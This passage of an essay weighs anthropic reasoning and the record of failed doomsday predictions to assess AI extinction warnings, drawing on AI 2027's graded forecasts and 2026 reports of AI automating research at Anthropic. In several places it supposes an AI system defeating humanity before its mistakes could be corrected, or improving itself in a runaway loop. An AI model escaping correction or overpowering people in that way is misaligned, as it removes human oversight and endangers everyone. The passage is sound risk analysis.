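Even with the narrow class, the argument works only if all the planets share one unknown risk. If half were dangerous and half safer, about 900 of every 910 surviving planets would be safer ones, and survivors should expect to live on one of those. A shared risk makes sense for vacuum decay, which depends on the laws of physics, but much less for supervolcanoes, which depend on a planet's geology. A similar point answers another objection to Thomas, from a reader who asked why our existence can't make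 us underestimate how common disasters are if it makes us overestimate how common habitable planets are. The reply was that Earth's long survival is poor evidence about other planets but good evidence about Earth.

*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow 2025) gives mathematical results that support parts of both positions. It considers sites where observers arise with an unknown probability. With one site, observers learn from their own existence that this probability is more likely to be high, under the counterparts of both SSA and SIA. Barlow calls it somewhat remarkable that they can learn this way even though they could never have observed their own absence. This supports Crisford's objection to the claim that existence is never evidence. But as the number of sites grows without limit, what observers learn from existing shrinks to nothing under the SSA-like rule, as the many-worlds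 defence requires, and stays the same under the SIA-like rule.

Barlow doesn't think this example settles which rule is right, and both rules give strange results in other cases. SIA strongly favours a larger universe before anyone has made an observation. Under the SSA-like rule, someone who discovers which of two zones they live in can become almost certain that observers are rare in the other zone, without looking there. Barlow thinks the second kind of problem is more serious.

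Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reach a similar result about the abundance of life. If there are N places where observers could arise, the existence of at least one observer mainly rules out probabilities well below 1 in N, which is very weak evidence when N is large. They also warn that an observer class smaller than the group the question covers produces wrong answers. Someone who asks what share of people in the United Kingdom are Welsh must treat themselves as a random member of a group at least as large as the United Kingdom. If the question is how often civilisations survive a cold war, a class that leaves out everyone who lived before a cold war looks too small. Their method gives the 2% answer for the 1,000 planets, not 50%.

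The narrow class is also hard to define outside a toy model. Crisford asks whether it should contain observers who live 4.5 billion years into their planet's history, 3.7 billion years after life began there, or 100,000 years after their ancestors learned to speak. Bostrom, who co-wrote *Anthropic Shadow*, had argued in the book *Anthropic Bias* that anthropic conclusions deserve scientific respect only if they don't depend heavily on the choice of observer class. He rejected the doomsday argument because it depends too heavily on that choice, and the anthropic shadow argument does too.

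Ignoring survival in the roulette game is a mistake even when there are many players. Suppose a single coin toss gives a million players either all dangerous guns or all safe ones. Some will almost certainly survive the first round either way. Using the narrow class, each survivor would still think the two kinds equally likely and see no reason not to switch to the other kind. If they all switch, an average of 999 of the million survive both rounds, compared with about 499,000 if they all keep their guns.

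## What failed predictions can show about AI

If survival is evidence, failed predictions of extinction can count against the people who made them. But Briggs and Cold Button Issues conflated how dangerous the world has been with how reliable predictors of doom are. Preachers might name the wrong disaster every time even if the world were dangerous. If it were very safe, even a good forecaster's predictions of catastrophe would usually be wrong, because few catastrophes would occur.

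### Fifty failures in a row

Suppose 50 people independently predicted human extinction by some date, and all 50 dates have passed. If each prediction had a 10% chance of coming true, the chance that all 50 would fail was about 0.5% (0.9^50). If each had a 0.1% chance, it was about 95%. The 50 failures are therefore about 185 times as likely if the predictors are the worse kind. Someone who initially thought the two kinds equally likely should now be more than 99% sure that these predictors are the worse kind.

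This calculation treats survival as evidence, as Crisford and Thomas do. If Cold Button Issues were right that survivors could only see failed predictions, the ratio would be 1.

Even a ratio of 185 shows less than it seems to. If each prediction had a 1% chance of coming true, there would still be a 61% chance that all 50 failed. The record therefore hardly helps to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, and a 1% chance of extinction is alarming. The warnings might also be informative. Suppose extinction normally has a one-in-a-million chance each year, and a forecaster can pick out years when the chance is 1 in 1,000. That forecaster's warnings are a thousand times more likely to come true than random guesses, but 50 in a row will still probably be wrong.

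The assumption of independence matters even more. If a single premise, such as the existence of a god who plans to end the world, decides all 50 predictions, 50 failures are no more informative than one, and the ratio falls from 185 to 1.1. The commenter who asked Briggs to define the reference class also asked how many independent messianic claims there are. The commenter could name Christianity and Judaism, but thought most religions were not very messianic.

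The result also applies only to people who make predictions the way those 50 did. The failure of scripture readers to date the apocalypse is little evidence about whether engineers can judge a machine they are building, unless the engineers reason in a similar way. Survival before a technology existed is also no test of that technology. Earth has always had volcanoes, so its long history is evidence about their danger, but the fact that nuclear weapons had killed nobody by 1944 did not show that they were safe. *Memetic Judo #1*, a list of replies to people who dismiss AI safety advocates as doomsday prophets, adds that the most destructive technology available has grown steadily more powerful, from clubs to nuclear arsenals.

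Forecasts of famine or social collapse, which make up most of Landau-Taylor's list, are a better test of predictors because people live to see them fail.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares the checkable forecasts of climate scientists and AI researchers. One review examined 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All of them correctly projected warming, and 10 matched the observed rate. AI researchers had a worse record. In a 1973 report on British AI research, the mathematician James Lighthill found that most people in the field were disappointed with the previous 25 years of work. Japan's Fifth Generation Project, which began in 1981 and cost $850 million, had achieved little when it ended in 1992. This is a fair way to compare predictors, but the AI researchers' failed predictions were promises of success. Their failure is a reason to expect powerful machines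 to arrive later than promised, but it doesn't suggest that those machines will be harmless.

### Rival comparisons

The same commenter offered Briggs three imaginary warnings that a listener would have been wrong to dismiss. In 1942, a physicist says that atomic weapons are coming, in perhaps 10 years or perhaps 100, and that humanity might go extinct if it doesn't prepare. In January 2020, a doctor doesn't know whether a new disease kills 0.1% or 10% of patients, but says it could kill millions unless the authorities lock down a province today. In 1519, an Aztec scout reports strangers in giant boats, and a few priests think a god may be returning. The listener ignores the priests, who have warned for years that the sun might not rise and have always been wrong, and the invaders destroy the empire.

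Briggs replied that the class covers only god-like creatures whose arrival brings heaven or destruction. Another commenter thought the Aztec case fitted that definition surprisingly well, except that it didn't bring heaven. The nearest example of a good outcome they could think of was the Perry expedition, the American naval mission that pressed Japan to open its ports in the 1850s. The first commenter said that European conquest was a good comparison, regardless of any resemblance to religion, because small groups with better technology and knowledge overwhelmed large societies, and an AI would also start out heavily outnumbered.

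The commenter's example of people acting on such a threat in advance was the Māori tribes of New Zealand, who bought European muskets and fought as many as 3,000 battles and raids between 1807 and 1837. Tribes that armed early gained territory, but the Māori as a whole lost heavily.

The three warnings show that a true warning can sound like a false one. They can't show how often such warnings come true, because the commenter wrote them with hindsight and chose events that had happened. A doctor who raised the alarm over every new disease would usually be wrong. The physicist of 1942 would have been right about the weapons, but so far not about extinction.

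Will Petillo, in a contribution to *Memetic Judo #1*, used a reference class of doomsday warnings that many relevant experts supported. He listed four from memory. He called the Malthusian crisis, in which population outgrows the food supply, false but hardly a doomsday prediction. He judged the ozone hole and nuclear war to be true dangers that cooperation averted, and climate change probably true if nobody had acted. Four cases are too few to give a useful rate of true warnings, and calling a danger "true but averted" requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. Still, the rate depends heavily on the class chosen, since it is near zero for Briggs's class and above a half for Petillo's.

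Another commenter argued that track records matter only to people who rely on somebody else's conclusion. A patient who takes a medicine on a doctor's word needs a reliable doctor. But if you are standing in sunshine and the world's most optimistic man tells you the weather is lovely, his optimism is no reason to doubt it, because you can see the sky. By the same reasoning, anyone who has examined the arguments about AI can set aside the record of people who believed other arguments.

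A mistake in a long argument is much harder to see than rain, so epistemic learned helplessness can be reasonable even in people who have examined the arguments. Many people haven't examined them. One commenter had asked a lot of effective altruists who worked on AI risk, or were interested in it, why they thought it was so important. The commenter reported that one of the first answers was usually that many smart people were worried. The track record of those smart people is relevant to anyone who gives that answer.

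The commenter with the three warnings eventually doubted how useful this "base-rate tennis" was, and thought it should change opinions much less than studying the details of AI. This understates how much the choice of reference class can matter. In the fire-alarm example, switching from all alarms to night alarms multiplied the odds of fire by almost 13, while the smell of smoke multiplied them by 20. But although someone can check for smoke, making more comparisons can't settle which class is right.

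### Collections of wrong predictions

At a public debate in Toronto in 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, listed old fears about new technology. Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and people believed train passengers couldn't breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. When his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio said AI was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun replied that people had said the same of computers 50 years earlier. He cited a website that collects newspaper clippings of mistaken predictions about technology.

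A website that collects only failed warnings has its own selection effect, so it can't show how often warnings fail. Suppose people had given serious warnings about 100 technologies. The website would list 70 warnings if 30 had been right and 10 if 90 had been right, and in both cases every warning listed would be wrong.

This selection effect can occur without anyone dying, and it is much easier to correct than the one Cold Button Issues described because the missing warnings can still be found. People who said airships were too dangerous for mass transport were right, as were those who warned about certain carcinogenic food additives and harmful pesticides.

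A defender of LeCun's conclusion could say that most technologies became safe because engineers learned from accidents. Engines used to catch fire often, and manufacturers responded with better engines, firewalls and extinguishers. A bad mistake might burn down a city, but the survivors could improve the design. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether this process will keep working. People who fear extinction think a sufficiently capable system could defeat humanity before anyone could correct the mistake.

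Popular lists also exaggerate the old fears. At a conference panel in late 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. A later search for such fears found Victorian doctors who worried that rail travel caused madness and New Yorkers angry about deadly overhead wires, but nobody who expected either invention to end the world. This agrees with Landau-Taylor's account of the period.

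The millennium bug is harder to classify, because the fault was real but at least some people overestimated the harm it would cause. Programmers feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000, and little went wrong. People often count this as a false alarm, although programmers had spent more than a decade fixing the problem. But roughly half of small businesses did nothing about it, and one person who had expected serious damage in those businesses later admitted to being wrong.

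### Who has cried wolf about AI?

Kevin Roose, the *New York Times* columnist who moderated Guo's panel, said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". But a prediction has failed only if someone said that one of those systems would end the world, or that disaster would come by a date that has now passed.

One writer who shares the advocates' worries asked on Twitter for examples and received none that met this standard. Critics had cited the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but it gave no date for a catastrophe. They had also cited OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2, but the company was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction. Another example was a policy group's proposal for strict rules on models above a size that developers had already passed without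 disaster. The writer considered the proposal a mistake but not a prediction. The closest thing to a false alarm was a claim, which the writer couldn't confirm, that the protest group StopAI had once said any model above the same size risked causing extinction.

The search was small, and most of the people who saw it probably agreed with the writer. Even if it missed nothing, having no failed predictions is different from having a good record. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI risk, has repeatedly declined to say when he expects disaster, so years without one count neither against him nor in his favor. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail before 2043. The writer would consider it fair to say that the movement as a whole had cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering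 humanity did not appear within ten years, by about 2035.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues took more of a risk in *AI 2027* (2025) by giving dates and numbers for how AI might develop from 2025 until it far surpassed humans. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In February 2026, two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo, checked the first year's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and raised that figure to about 75% in July.

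| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| The leading AI company takes in $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| The leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth this much by October |
| AI agents can order food or book travel but struggle to attract users | Correct |

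The SWE-bench prediction had a specific date and clearly failed. None of these predictions is about doom, but unlike two thousand years of prophecy, they test the same forecasters on the same subject. The forecasters expected things to happen too soon, the mistake Landau-Taylor attributes to prophets of doom, though their error was modest. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise to superintelligence that *AI 2027* placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

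### The case from 2025 and the evidence of 2026

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, drew a much stronger conclusion from the same period. In the usual case for extinction, AI improves itself in a runaway loop, as the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, then becomes superintelligent and pursues goals that are lethal to people. El Louadi found no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness, and no lethal misalignment that resisted correction in 2023–2025. He argued that 60 years without these developments should prompt a "Bayesian update toward skepticism" about near-term catastrophe.

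How much the absence of a runaway loop should lower our estimate of AI risk depends on what people who believe in the danger expected to see by then. *AI 2027* also predicted no such loop in 2025, so its absence was about equally likely under that forecast and El Louadi's scepticism (a likelihood ratio of about 1). It counts only against people who expected the loop by 2025. Most of the 60 years without a loop are no better as evidence, because the computers of 1975, for example, couldn't have started one whether or not Good was right.

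El Louadi's graphs don't add much. One shows smooth progress with no sudden acceleration, but El Louadi calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a standard formula relating computing power to performance, so it would be smooth even if AI systems had been improving their own design. Another shows yearly gains on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose, but gains on any test shrink as scores approach 100%. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which combines many tests into one index, found that progress became 90% faster in April 2024, well within El Louadi's period. This is evidence against the smooth line, but not evidence that AI was improving itself, because the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of models trained to reason step by step.

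El Louadi conceded that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration, and one came within a year. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out ways to track how much of the company's research AI does. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and used its model Claude to rate how far AI had automated each type of work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

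Between August and October 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence.

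The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the group had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The same forecasters expected too much progress in 2025 and too little in 2026.

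These figures undermine El Louadi's claim about the first step. If the lack of AI-driven research was a reason for scepticism in 2025, the arrival of such research in 2026 must be a reason for concern. The figures don't establish the runaway loop, since people still direct the work, or show that a superintelligent system would be lethal. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Roose's observation that the world has survived each new system is therefore compatible with growing danger.

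The AI Futures forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Neither deadline has passed. A sceptic might give the second outcome a 5% chance and a forecaster 50%. If it doesn't happen in time, that will favour the sceptic by only 1.9 to 1, but if it does, that will favour the forecaster by 10 to 1.
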